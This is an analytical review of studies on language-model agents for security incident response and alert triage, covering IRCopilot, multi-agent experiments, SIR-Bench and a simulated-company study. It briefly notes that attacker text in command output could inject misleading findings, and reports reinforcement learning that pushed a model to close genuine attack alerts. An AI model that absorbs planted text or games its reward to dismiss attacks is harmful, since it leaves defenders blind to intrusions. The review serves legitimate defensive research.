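The one-in-five rule makes the system look more reliable than it is. A system that failed 60 per cent of its attempts would still succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92 per cent of machines (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). IRCopilot succeeded in 67 per cent of single attempts and solved only 13 of the 35 machines in all five attempts.

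Lin and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that several specialists often work on the same incident separately, and only one has to succeed. *PentestGPT* used the same rule for break-ins, where it makes more sense because an attacker who gets into a machine knows that the attempt worked. A responder with five different accounts of an intrusion still has to decide which is right, and the trial did not test how they might do so.

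The trial also suggests that the benchmark score of 128 may reflect good runs more than typical ones. The trial's 35 machines include all 12 from the benchmark, as their names and costs show. IRCopilot never fully solved two of the 12, Where-1S-tHe-Hacker and Linux 2, which matches the benchmark results. On the other ten, where it completed every sub-task in the benchmark, it succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts in the trial.

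The last test used copies of five personal computers and servers that real attackers had broken into. XuanJi publishes the copies with private data removed. One machine ran Windows and four ran Linux, and at least two of the attacks involved hijacking the machine to mine cryptocurrency. IRCopilot solved all five at least once and succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts, at $0.25 to $0.90 per machine.

This is encouraging because these were real intrusions rather than exercises. But the investigations were short, with three to six tasks each, compared with an average of almost 11 in the benchmark. The least reliable result, two successes in five attempts, was on one of the cryptocurrency cases. Five cases are also too few to support broad conclusions about real incidents.

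### Two failures that remained

On Where-1S-tHe-Hacker, IRCopilot repeated the base models' mistake about the stored cryptographic key, recommending a search for general file-access events instead of event 5058.

None of the four roles was likely to detect this mistake. The Planner could list the task correctly without the number. The Generator could suggest several searches, but that helps only if one of them is right. The wrong search would run normally and might return real file-access records, leaving no error message or contradiction for the Reflector to detect. Using o1 did not help either.

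The other example is Squid Game, a hard machine on the TryHackMe platform. IRCopilot failed all five attempts at it. The task is to analyse malicious Word documents containing macros, small programs that run inside a document. Attackers often obfuscate macros, scrambling the code so that it still runs but is hard to read.

The tool oledump listed the parts of the first document and marked part 8 as a macro. The model then gave the correct command to extract the macro's code. It also asked for the contents of part 1, a 114-byte description of the file, which was unlikely to help. The extracted code was so obfuscated that the model could not follow it. An analyst would normally decode it in stages, and perhaps run the macro on an isolated machine to see what it does.

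### Did the model lack knowledge?

Lin and colleagues say the remaining failures occur because IRCopilot does not add to the base model's knowledge of attacks, investigation, analysis or response. *PentestGPT* gives a similar explanation for its own poor results on hard machines.

The explanation fits the event number, because the model lacked one fact that neither a better plan nor a review by the same model could supply. It fits the Word macro less well, since the model could identify the right tool and how to extract the code but lacked a way to carry out long, exact decoding. Software that decodes macros, or permission to write and run a short program, might have helped more than extra knowledge.

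GPT-4o missed 36 sub-tasks when working alone but only 2 in IRCopilot. If the scaffold added no knowledge, GPT-4o already knew enough to complete the other 34 but had failed to use that knowledge. For the hidden account, for example, it produced both correct methods once it had instructions to suggest alternatives.

But the scaffold did add some knowledge. The specialists' order of priorities is advice on how to investigate a compromised machine, which a base model working alone did not receive. Some of the gain may have come from this advice rather than the division into roles. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues would have had to give a base model the same advice in an ordinary prompt.

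Retrieval should help when the model lacks a fact. A reference page on Windows event numbers would have been enough to answer the question about the key. Lin and colleagues tried adding retrieval to IRCopilot, but report that it made the system slower and more expensive without the improvement they expected. They give no figures and do not describe the documents it searched. If they added retrieval to the finished GPT-4o version, it could have helped complete at most two more sub-tasks, so the benchmark could have shown little benefit.

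IRCopilot's disappointing attempt at retrieval is weak evidence against the method, because other systems have had better results with it. Sleeba C and Nath report that retrieval raised the success rate of AutoBnB-RAG, a team of agents tested on simulated incidents, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) combined retrieval with extra training in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, and achieved recovery times up to 22 per cent shorter than those of much larger models.

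### The person who runs the commands

IRCopilot cannot act on a machine by itself, so a security expert ran its commands and returned the output without adding ideas, as in the base-model tests. Lin and colleagues also see the person as a safeguard, and propose running the model on a separate computer while the victim's own staff relay information to and from it, so that the model never has direct access to private data.

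Running IRCopilot on a separate computer protects its software from an intruder, but not the text it reads. If the payroll intruder's misleading file name appeared in a command's output, it would still reach the Analyst and might then go into the task tree as a finding. None of the tests included prompt injection.

The expert was also less neutral than the procedure suggests, because on Windows the Generator sometimes describes what to do on screen instead of giving a command. The expert has to interpret that description and may fill in missing details without noticing. A less experienced responder might get worse results from the same instructions.

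Lin and colleagues justify the Reflector partly by saying that users without specialist knowledge cannot tell when a model's advice is bad, but they did not test IRCopilot with such users. Sleeba C and Nath asked a DeepSeek model, in five different wordings, whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware (malicious software that locks files and demands payment). Three answers recommended turning it off, and two warned against doing so immediately. They regard the warning as correct, because shutting down can destroy encryption keys held in memory. A user without specialist knowledge who asked only once could easily have received the wrong advice and might not have recognized it.

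A bad command does little harm on a practice machine, where the tester can start again with a fresh copy, but in a real incident it may erase evidence needed for the next step. A responder using IRCopilot would therefore need to refuse to run some of its commands, which was not part of the testers' role.

### How closely the design fits its test

Lin and colleagues designed IRCopilot to prevent failures they had studied on the 12 benchmark machines, then tested it on the same machines. The gain from 94 to 128 is therefore hard to interpret, because some of the improvements may apply only to those exercises.

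The Planner's instructions contain likely examples. They prohibit searching the whole machine with the Linux commands `find` or `grep`, which rules out the keyword search that failed on Linux 1. But in real incidents, responders have good reasons to search broadly. Once the payroll analyst knows the intruder's address, it makes sense to search every available log for it. The instructions also give a "flag field" as an example of an unclear objective, and flags exist only in exercises.

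IRCopilot succeeded in 75 of 115 attempts (65 per cent) on the 23 machines in the later trial that were not in the benchmark, compared with 43 of 60 (72 per cent) on the benchmark machines. The small difference is partial evidence that much of its ability carries over to other exercises.

The difference was larger, however, among machines rated medium. IRCopilot succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts on medium machines in the benchmark and 31 of 60 on those outside it. All four medium machines that it never solved were outside the benchmark, including two exercises in reading database logs. This could mean that the design fits the benchmark too closely or that the other machines were harder. The experts' difficulty ratings had little connection with how well the base models did, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

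Like the benchmark machines, new exercises come with a list of things to find, and IRCopilot copies that list into its objectives. Newer models still investigate poorly without such guidance. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 of them struggled to find intrusions that no alert had revealed.

A more basic problem is that Lin and colleagues did not run GPT-4o alone on the 23 additional machines, so there is no way to tell how many of the 75 successes depended on the scaffold.

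## Experiments on dividing the work among several agents

Lin and colleagues left open whether a single session could have performed as well as IRCopilot's four roles. Other researchers have tested different ways of dividing incident work among agents. The agents usually share one base model, so any benefit must come from their instructions, the information included in each call or the extra computation.

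### Five defenders and a 20-sided die

An early experiment used Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for training people in incident response. One player, the incident captain, sets up four hidden attack cards. The cards show how the intruder got in, gained further access, controlled machines and removed data, and kept a way back in. The other players, the defenders, have ten turns to reveal all four. Each turn, they choose a procedure card, such as a firewall log review, and roll a 20-sided die. Some procedures add 3 to the roll, and a total of 11 or more succeeds. A successful roll reveals a hidden card only if the procedure can detect that attack.

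Liu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o play the captain and five defenders, who discussed each move in a group chat. Liu used this system, AutoBnB, to compare teams that had a leader, teams that decided jointly and teams that mixed experts with beginners. Each of these three types had a generalist and a specialist version, making six kinds of team in all.

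Each team played 20 games and won between 12 and 14. Of the 120 games, the teams won 79 and lost 12. Another 13 ended as authorised security tests, one of the game's random events, and 16 were invalid, for instance because they stopped early. Liu credits clear leadership for some of the best results, but a difference of two wins in 20 games could easily be luck.

*AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) added retrieval and two teams whose members had instructions to challenge each other. After a failed attempt, the captain could search a library and share the results. One library held 125 web pages, more than half from Wikipedia, and the other held 100 invented news stories about incidents. Each team played 30 games under each condition.

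| Team | Games won, no retrieval | With web pages | With invented news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, generalists | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Leader, specialists | 30% | 43% | 63% |
| Joint decisions, generalists | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| Joint decisions, specialists | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Experts and beginners, generalists | 23% | 40% | 43% |
| Experts and beginners, specialists | 30% | 37% | 70% |
| Arguing, generalists | 23% | 43% | 47% |
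| Arguing, specialists | 30% | 47% | 53% |
| All teams | 27% | 44% | 54% |

Without retrieval, each team won between 6 and 10 of its 30 games. Chance alone would usually produce a wider spread, so there is no sign that team structure mattered. Retrieval had a much clearer effect, but some of it may be specific to the game. A model wrote the news stories from the game's cards, and the stories describe which procedures uncover which attacks. Liu and Anwar used different combinations of cards for the stories and the test games, but the same pairing of attack and procedure could still appear in both.

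The captain may also have given away answers, because it knows the hidden cards and writes the searches. In a game based on a real breach, one search returned material on credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on other services. Credential stuffing was one of the hidden cards, and the defenders revealed it on the next turn.

Bad dice rolls explain only a small part of the losses. A procedure without a bonus succeeds half the time, so a team that chose a suitable procedure every turn would win about 83 per cent of its games, or about 97 per cent with the bonus on every roll. The game can therefore test whether a team chooses sensible places to look, but not whether it understands what it finds there, because the defenders never read a log.

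Neither study tested one agent playing the game alone, so the results do not show whether five defenders are better than one. The win rates of the two versions are not comparable, because the later version has more attack cards and omits a rule that made teams wait three turns before reusing a procedure.

### Three prompts for one failed software update

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) compares one assistant with several agents on a production failure. After an update to version 2.4.0, a login service returns errors on 45 per cent of requests. The correct response is to go back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connection settings. Because the incident is not an intrusion, there is no attacker to hide evidence or react to the repair.

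All 348 trials used this incident. One assistant handled it in 116 trials and a group of three agents in another 116. The remaining 116 simulated a person reading dashboards, using estimated times. Both AI systems ran on TinyLlama, a very small open model with about a billion parameters. The single assistant received one prompt asking for a diagnosis, repair steps and an assessment of the risks. The other system divided the job into three calls:

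1. A diagnosis specialist reads the error rates and other measurements and names the cause.
2. A remediation planner receives the diagnosis and writes repair steps, including commands, version numbers and settings.
3. A risk assessor receives those steps and evaluates their risks.

Ordinary code then combines the three answers into a report. Drammeh scored each set of recommendations with the formula

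decision quality = 0.4V + 0.3S + 0.3R.

V is validity, the share of proposed actions that are technically possible. S is specificity, which depends on details such as version numbers and exact commands. R is correctness, based on how many words an action shares with the known solution. All three range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | One assistant | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
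| Specificity | 0.007 | 0.557 |
| Correctness | 0.003 | 0.417 |
| Decision quality | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Trials scoring above 0.5 | 2 of 115 | 116 of 116 |
| Average time | 41.6 seconds | 40.3 seconds |

These figures leave out one trial in which the single assistant took 4,009 seconds.

The scoring favours the three agents. Any valid action earns 0.4, even "check the logs", and the single assistant rarely scored higher. Software awards the specificity marks by searching for text such as version numbers and commands, and the planner's prompt includes explicit instructions to provide these.

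The correctness score can also be higher for bad advice. An instruction to "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo" shares four of the known solution's nine words and scores 0.5. "Do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0" shares five and would score 0.75, although it advises against the correct repair.

The prompts may also have contained different information. The risk assessor's printed prompt names 2.3.0 as the last stable version, but the single assistant's does not. Drammeh says that all trials used the same context, so the printed prompts may be incomplete. If they are complete, the single assistant could only have guessed the version number.

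The complete lack of variation in the scores is also hard to explain. Drammeh used a temperature of 0.7, which normally makes a model's wording vary between runs, and three calls give it more chances to vary than one. Identical scores in 116 trials could mean that the code combining the answers fixed part of the action list. Drammeh instead attributes them to the orchestration, the way the system divides and sequences the calls.

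Drammeh acknowledges that the agents are only separate prompts to the same model, and lists shorter prompts and more structured output among the likely reasons for the gain. Drammeh could have tested these reasons by giving a single call the planner's detailed instructions and a required format, or by running all three prompts in one session. Without those tests, the results fit the simpler explanation that a very small model needs narrow instructions. Drammeh expects the gap to shrink with larger models.

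### A fixed sequence for investigating an alert

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a workflow for the first stage of an investigation. Code sets the order of the steps, and the model has limited choices within them.

1. An overview query counts the events and alerts in the network log and lists the most common alert types and addresses.
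2. The Investigator, a model call, reads the alert and the overview. It selects up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords for searching the login and system logs.
3. Code checks and runs the queries, restricting them to the relevant period and returning at most five rows for each.
4. A second call, the Summary, extracts the important evidence and estimates how confident a verdict can be.
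5. A third call, the Verdict, reads the summary and answers malicious, benign or uncertain. It can also send the case back to the Investigator once.

Eilertsen and colleagues tested the workflow on two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack that included password guessing and one from a quiet period. They invented an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and ran the workflow 100 times on each set with each of four models. For comparison, they gave the Verdict call only the alert and the overview.

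| Model | Attack identified, Verdict alone | Attack identified, workflow | Quiet period cleared, Verdict alone | Quiet period cleared, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

The paper says that the Verdict call alone labelled the attack benign, but its results table shows that the answer was "uncertain" in 264 of 400 runs. That answer was reasonable because the overview covered only the network log, while some of the strongest evidence, 286 failed logins to one account, came from the keyword search. The experiment shows the value of collecting evidence, not of dividing the work. A fairer comparison would have given a single call the same search results, or let one agent run the searches in a single session.

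The quiet period matters more for a SOC's workload, since most alerts are false positives. The workflow wrongly called it malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini, which identified the attack every time, answered "uncertain" in all 100 quiet runs, despite requesting a second pass in 98 of them. An analyst would still have to check all 100. Gemma did better without the workflow only because it called everything benign. Repeating two cases 100 times measures consistency but gives little evidence of accuracy on other incidents.

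### Comparisons with the same tools

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a team of agents with a single agent that had the same tools and the same limit on using them. In the team, one agent decides what kind of alert has arrived, others gather evidence and another writes the verdict. The team achieved an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged alerts that are real with the share of real alerts that the system flags.

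The team used 23,600 tokens and 152 seconds per alert, compared with 4,152 tokens and 45 seconds for the single agent. Its evidence agents also followed written checks, such as whether someone could have travelled between two logins more than 500 miles apart. Some of the gain may come from these checks. Expert routines like these, which *SecRespond* also examines, could be included in a single agent's prompt.

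*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the roles themselves. Its system, AIDA, has three model roles. A Strategist gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, an Adversary challenges the verdict without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a Judge decides. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles while keeping the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same access to evidence. The table converts their published rates into numbers of alerts.

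| Roles | Attacks caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246 harmless alerts) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Adding both roles to the Strategist removed four false alarms but caught no more attacks, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens. The difference in F1, 0.952 against 0.917, was not statistically significant. A SOC more worried about missed attacks than false alarms would do better with the Strategist and Judge than with the full system, at less than half the cost.

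AIDA scored 0.958 on a larger set of 1,247 alerts, while five common single-agent methods scored between 0.371 and 0.744. The Strategist did almost as well as the full system on the smaller set, so most of AIDA's advantage probably comes from how it investigates. It is instructed to treat a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence, not as proof that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

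None of these security studies gave a single agent the same token budget as the team. However, extra tokens do not always help. One of the five single-agent methods ran three investigations and took a majority vote. It used 28,002 tokens per alert and missed 31 more attacks than the simplest method, which used 5,075.

When a model reviewed its own verdicts in the same session, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. AIDA's Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all correctly. These results support giving the checker a separate session, as IRCopilot does with its Reflector. But all 31 corrections removed false alarms, so the Judge caught none of the attacks that the Strategist had missed.

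### How errors pass between agents

After a handover, an agent may not have the evidence it needs to notice an earlier mistake. In Drammeh's printed prompts, the planner receives the diagnosis but not the measurements behind it, so it cannot check the cause before proposing a repair. The Verdict call in the alert workflow likewise depends on the summary. In the payroll case, if the summary left out the scheduled task, the Verdict call would receive no information about it.

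AIDA reduces this problem by showing the retrieved evidence to all three roles, but none of them sees evidence that the search missed. In a second simulated attack, a scan tried many different web paths, and the Strategist searched for only one of them. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed on the wrong verdict.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain the cost of handovers with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If an agent writes a message M using only the evidence E, then M cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y than E does:

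I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; E).

A single agent that made perfect use of the evidence would not need another agent's summary, because summarizing the evidence cannot add information to it. Tran and Kiela report that single agents can match or beat teams on questions requiring several connected facts when both are limited to the same number of reasoning tokens. They attribute many of the reported advantages of teams to computation that the comparisons did not count.

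Real models use long inputs imperfectly. By the same argument, teams should become more competitive with a single agent when that agent uses its context poorly, as it likely does with long logs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of models analysing security incidents, compared one continuous session with a workflow that splits the investigation into separate stages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13 to 24 percentage points higher with the split workflow, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o also improved. Some of the benefit of multiple agents may therefore come from starting each task with a shorter context, which a scaffold can do without assigning different roles.

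The best-controlled evidence comes from outside incident response. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched limits on computation. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item, while a team used much of its limited computation discussing those steps.

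Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' transcripts that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These figures reflect extra work caused by poor coordination, not the number of wrong final answers. The teams' overall failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

An incident contains both kinds of work. In the payroll case, separate agents could search the mail, endpoint and firewall logs at the same time, but they would have to trace the intruder from the clerk's PC to the file server one step at a time. Extra agents may also become less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks in a set.

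## Alert triage: two tests of what a model keeps and what it dismisses

An analyst who investigates a harmless alert will usually discover that the system escalated it by mistake, but an alert about a real attack may never be reviewed again once it is closed. A system can avoid missing attacks by escalating every alert, or avoid false alarms by closing every alert, so a useful test has to measure both errors.

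Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well language models triage alerts. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent recognised 97.1 per cent of attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that models removed 31 to 44 per cent of already detected attacks from the analysts' queue by closing their alerts.

### How 129 incident patterns became 794 cases

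Begimher and colleagues work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. They took records of incidents that AWS responders had handled, removed the customers' details and reduced them to 129 patterns. Software called Once Upon A Threat then replayed the patterns in real cloud accounts:

1. A script builds an environment like the original, with similar servers, storage and access permissions.
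2. The attack runs from a machine in a separate account. The steps keep their original order but happen faster.
3. The software matches each step to the entries it left in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its cloud services. This produces a list of findings that an investigation should report.
4. Security engineers add findings that require inference and remove any that the available records could not support.

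A language model then wrote variations on each pattern, changing names, regions, times and sometimes the attacker's technique. Engineers rejected about 15 per cent of the variations because they were unrealistic or contained too little evidence.

The finished benchmark has 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a storage folder that its owner made public on purpose. Each pattern has about six versions on average, so the benchmark has much less variety than 794 separate incidents would.

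### Novel findings and a sceptical judge

An agent could score well on verdicts by learning that certain alerts are usually real, without examining any evidence. It could then write a convincing report by rewording the alert, which Begimher and colleagues call "alert parroting". They therefore also count novel findings. A finding is novel if it is not in the alert, gives independent evidence for or against an attack, and required the agent to use a tool. In the payroll case, reporting that someone logged in from abroad only repeats the alert, but the scheduled task on the clerk's PC would be a novel finding.

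The benchmark uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, to decide whether an agent has reported an expected finding. A score above 0.42 counts as a match. The team chose this threshold because it agreed best with human markers, at 91.3 per cent. They also tried a language model as the marker, but people often disagreed with it.

ROUGE-L compares wording, not meaning. "The role never accessed the payroll folder" would closely match "The role accessed the payroll folder", while an accurate paraphrase might not.

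An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, separately checks whether the evidence supports the verdict. It assumes that no security activity took place unless there is concrete evidence beyond the alert. In the payroll case, a report that the foreign login "may indicate compromise" should fail, but one that identifies the remote-control program should pass.

This approach makes it harder for an agent to get credit for a lucky guess that an alert is real. It seems less suited to checking dismissals, because an agent that searches badly, finds nothing and closes the alert matches the judge's starting assumption that the alert is not real.

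### Right verdicts from thin investigations

Begimher and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. The agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases.

| Type of incident | Attacks detected | Harmless cases rejected | Novel findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (password guessing) | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
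| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| All, as published | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |

In cases of malicious file execution, the agent could reach the right verdict despite a thin investigation. It detected 96.3 per cent of these attacks but reported only 18 per cent of the novel findings. It also called more than half of the harmless cases attacks, so much of its success in this category may have come from its readiness to escalate.

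Begimher and colleagues attribute the low coverage to CloudTrail, which does not record the programs that run inside a server. That explains why the agent found few things in total, but it explains the low percentage less well, because the engineers were supposed to have removed findings that the records could not support.

The agent used every expected tool in every investigation, so it must have searched for the wrong things or failed to report what the searches returned.

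A thin investigation can be enough for triage, where the immediate question is whether to escalate, but it gives the next analyst little to work with. If the agent correctly escalated the payroll alert but reported only the foreign login, a hurried responder might reset the clerk's password and leave the intruder in control of the file server.

### Inconsistencies in the published scores

Begimher and colleagues combine the two triage rates into one score. With D for the share of attacks detected, R for the share of harmless cases rejected and β = 3, the printed formula is

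F = (1 + β²)DR ÷ (β²D + R).

With D = 0.971 and R = 0.734, the printed formula gives about 0.75, but the published score is 0.942. Changing the denominator to β²R + D gives 0.94. This version also fits the stated aim of giving more weight to detection, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the score.

Even when calculated correctly, the score can be high despite many false alarms. The agent scored 0.891 on malicious file execution, above the team's estimate of 0.86 for human analysts, although it rejected fewer than half of the harmless cases.

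The rejection rates are also inconsistent. The rates for the four categories work out to about 219 rejections among the 319 harmless cases, or 69 per cent, not the overall 73.4 per cent. That would mean about 100 false alarms instead of 85.

The coverage of novel findings has a similar problem. The published overall figure, 41.9 per cent, equals the figure for the best category, although the other three are lower. Weighting the categories by number of attacks gives about 34 per cent, which is probably closer to the truth. The results also list more attacks with at least five novel findings (68.4 per cent) than with at least three (64.6 per cent), which is impossible.

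None of these errors changes the detection rate, which agrees with the results for each category. But the team tested only its own agent and does not name the underlying model. It also took its human comparison figures, 85 to 90 per cent of attacks detected and 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms rejected, from general SOC figures, not from analysts working on the same cases.

AWS also has a commercial interest in the subject. It launched an investigative agent for its customers in November 2025, and Begimher wrote the blog post introducing it (AWS, 2025). The product uses the same sources of evidence as the tested agent, though the paper does not identify them as the same system.

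The commercial service applies ordinary filtering first. According to AWS's *Security Incident Response* page, automated triage removes over 99 per cent of the findings it processes. This filtering matters because 60 per cent of the benchmark's cases are attacks, a proportion few SOCs would see in their unfiltered alerts. If the agent had the same error rates on 1,000 alerts that included 10 attacks, it would escalate nearly all 10 attacks and about 263 harmless alerts, so fewer than one in 25 escalated alerts would be attacks.

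### Canale's simulated company

SIR-Bench gives its agent a case to investigate, so it cannot measure attacks that never raise an alert. Canale simulated an entire 200-person company to count those too. The company's systems follow Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure and produce about 415,000 events a day in 35 kinds of log. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and overnight backups.

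Events pass through four stages:

1. Detectors compare events with fixed rules and with the usual behaviour of each person, device and service. Anything suspicious becomes a signal.
2. A second program combines signals about the same person or machine into a risk score and raises an alert when the score is high enough. In the full version, some of the risk also spreads to linked accounts and machines.
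3. A language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role and working hours. It answers malicious, benign or needs review, and gives its confidence.
4. A fixed policy, written as ordinary code, limits which alerts the model can close.

Canale first tested two models, Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with a simpler version of the second stage and no policy. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. The test covered two simulated days containing 73 attacks, of which the first two stages had detected 39.

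| Version | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | Attacks still visible (of 73) | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 39 | 32.7 |
| Flash-lite | 17 | 22 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with limits on closing | 11 | 28 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 | 27 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9 | 30 | 9.3 |

Without limits or search tools, both models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives but also lost 31 to 44 per cent of the detected attacks. Canale counts an attack as lost only when the model closes every alert about it. By that measure, the payroll intrusion would not count as lost if the model closed one alert about it but left another, about the file server, open.

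The models received events from real attacks and classified them as harmless. Hallucinated evidence did not cause these errors, because neither model cited an event that was missing from its input. Background information, such as roles and working hours, helped with the classification. When Canale withheld it, flash-lite kept 21 per cent of all attacks instead of 30 per cent, and its false positives did not fall.

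### Training that encouraged the model to close alerts

Canale also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to do the same work. The model first learned from alerts labeled with the correct answers (supervised training). It then tried several answers to each alert and received a score for each one (reinforcement learning).

Canale left ten attack types out of the training to test whether it would carry over to new attacks. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of the alerts for these attacks. Reinforcement learning raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43 and 86 per cent. A second round of supervised training reduced the figure to 13 per cent, so further training was not harmful in itself.

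The scoring system may explain this. The model gained 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review scored 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 if it was not. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, closing it scored (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, while review scored 0.5p. Closing therefore scored higher on average whenever p was below 0.4.

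Few SOCs would want to close an alert with a 39 per cent chance of being an attack. If a team would accept 100 unnecessary reviews to avoid missing one attack, it should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below 1 per cent.

Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 for closing an attack should have made the model more cautious, but it clearly helped in only one of two runs. One reason is that the training method rescales the scores within each group of answers, which often cancels out the larger penalty.

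Specialised training can look much more effective when the test resembles the training data. When Canale included all the attack types in training, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27 to 16 per cent, though in a single run. The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* that a small model trained to triage alerts from Windows machines outperformed general models many times its size. A SOC considering such a model should ask how it performs on attack types left out of training.

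### Limiting which alerts a model may close

Canale concludes that a language model should not filter alerts on its own authority. In the recommended system, the policy sends some alerts to analysts without consulting the model:

- A rare and severe signal goes straight to an analyst. It must have a severity score of at least 0.9 and come from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day.
- An alert with a combined risk of 0.9 or more also goes straight to an analyst.
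- The model reviews the remaining alerts. It can close one only by answering benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

The payroll case shows how these limits would work, using invented severity scores. Each signal has a weight w = s ÷ (1 + f/10), where s is its severity and f is the number of times its rule fires per day. This reduces the influence of rules that fire constantly. A new signal changes the existing risk r to

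1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

At 09:47 the foreign login triggers a rule that fires twice a day, producing a signal with a severity of 0.6. The signal's weight is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5, so the risk attached to the clerk's account rises from 0 to 0.5. An alert requires at least 0.7, so the system does not raise one yet.

The risk halves every six hours, and by 10:20 it has fallen to about 0.47. The new scheduled task then produces a signal of severity 0.8, from a rule that fires six times a day. The signal's weight is 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5, so the risk rises to 1 − (0.53 × 0.5), or about 0.73, and the system now raises an alert.

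Since the risk of 0.73 is below 0.9, the policy lets the model review the alert. Suppose the model concludes that the clerk is travelling and that the IT department installed the program. If it answers benign with a confidence of 0.8, the policy overrules it and sends the alert to an analyst. If its confidence is 0.95, the alert closes. If the second signal had a weight of 0.85, the risk would have reached 0.92 and the policy would not have let the model review the alert.

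The example also shows two drawbacks of the design. Waiting for a second signal delays the alert by half an hour, during which a password reset might have ended the attack. After raising an alert, the system raises no more about the same account for six hours, even if the model wrongly closed the first. It could still raise alerts about the administrator's account and the file server.

The confidence limit works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct. Canale's specially trained models gave 0.9 for every answer because their training examples all did, so every answer passed the limit. When one of these models replaced Gemini 4 in the full system, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

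### Results of the full system

Canale ran the full system with Gemini 4 on three two-day simulations, then fixed its settings and repeated the test on three new simulations.

| | First three simulations | Three fresh simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model answered | 102 | 105 |
| Dependent on the model | 25 | 23 |
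| Lost by the model | 0 | 4 |
| Attacks kept | 61% | 57% |
| False positives per day, before and after the model | 17.8 and 5.8 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

Because of the limits, the model did not handle most of the detected attacks, but it still made mistakes with the rest. In the first three simulations, it closed 109 alerts containing evidence of attacks. No attack was missed entirely, because each had at least one other alert. Many of these extra alerts come from spreading risk between linked accounts and machines. They protect against a wrong closure but add to the analysts' work.

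Removing the limits on closing alerts would have lost four attacks in the first three simulations and reduced false positives from 5.8 to 3.3 a day. Improving the earlier stages had a much larger effect. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent of all attacks with alerts from the simpler system and 67 per cent with alerts from the full system, with the same number of false positives.

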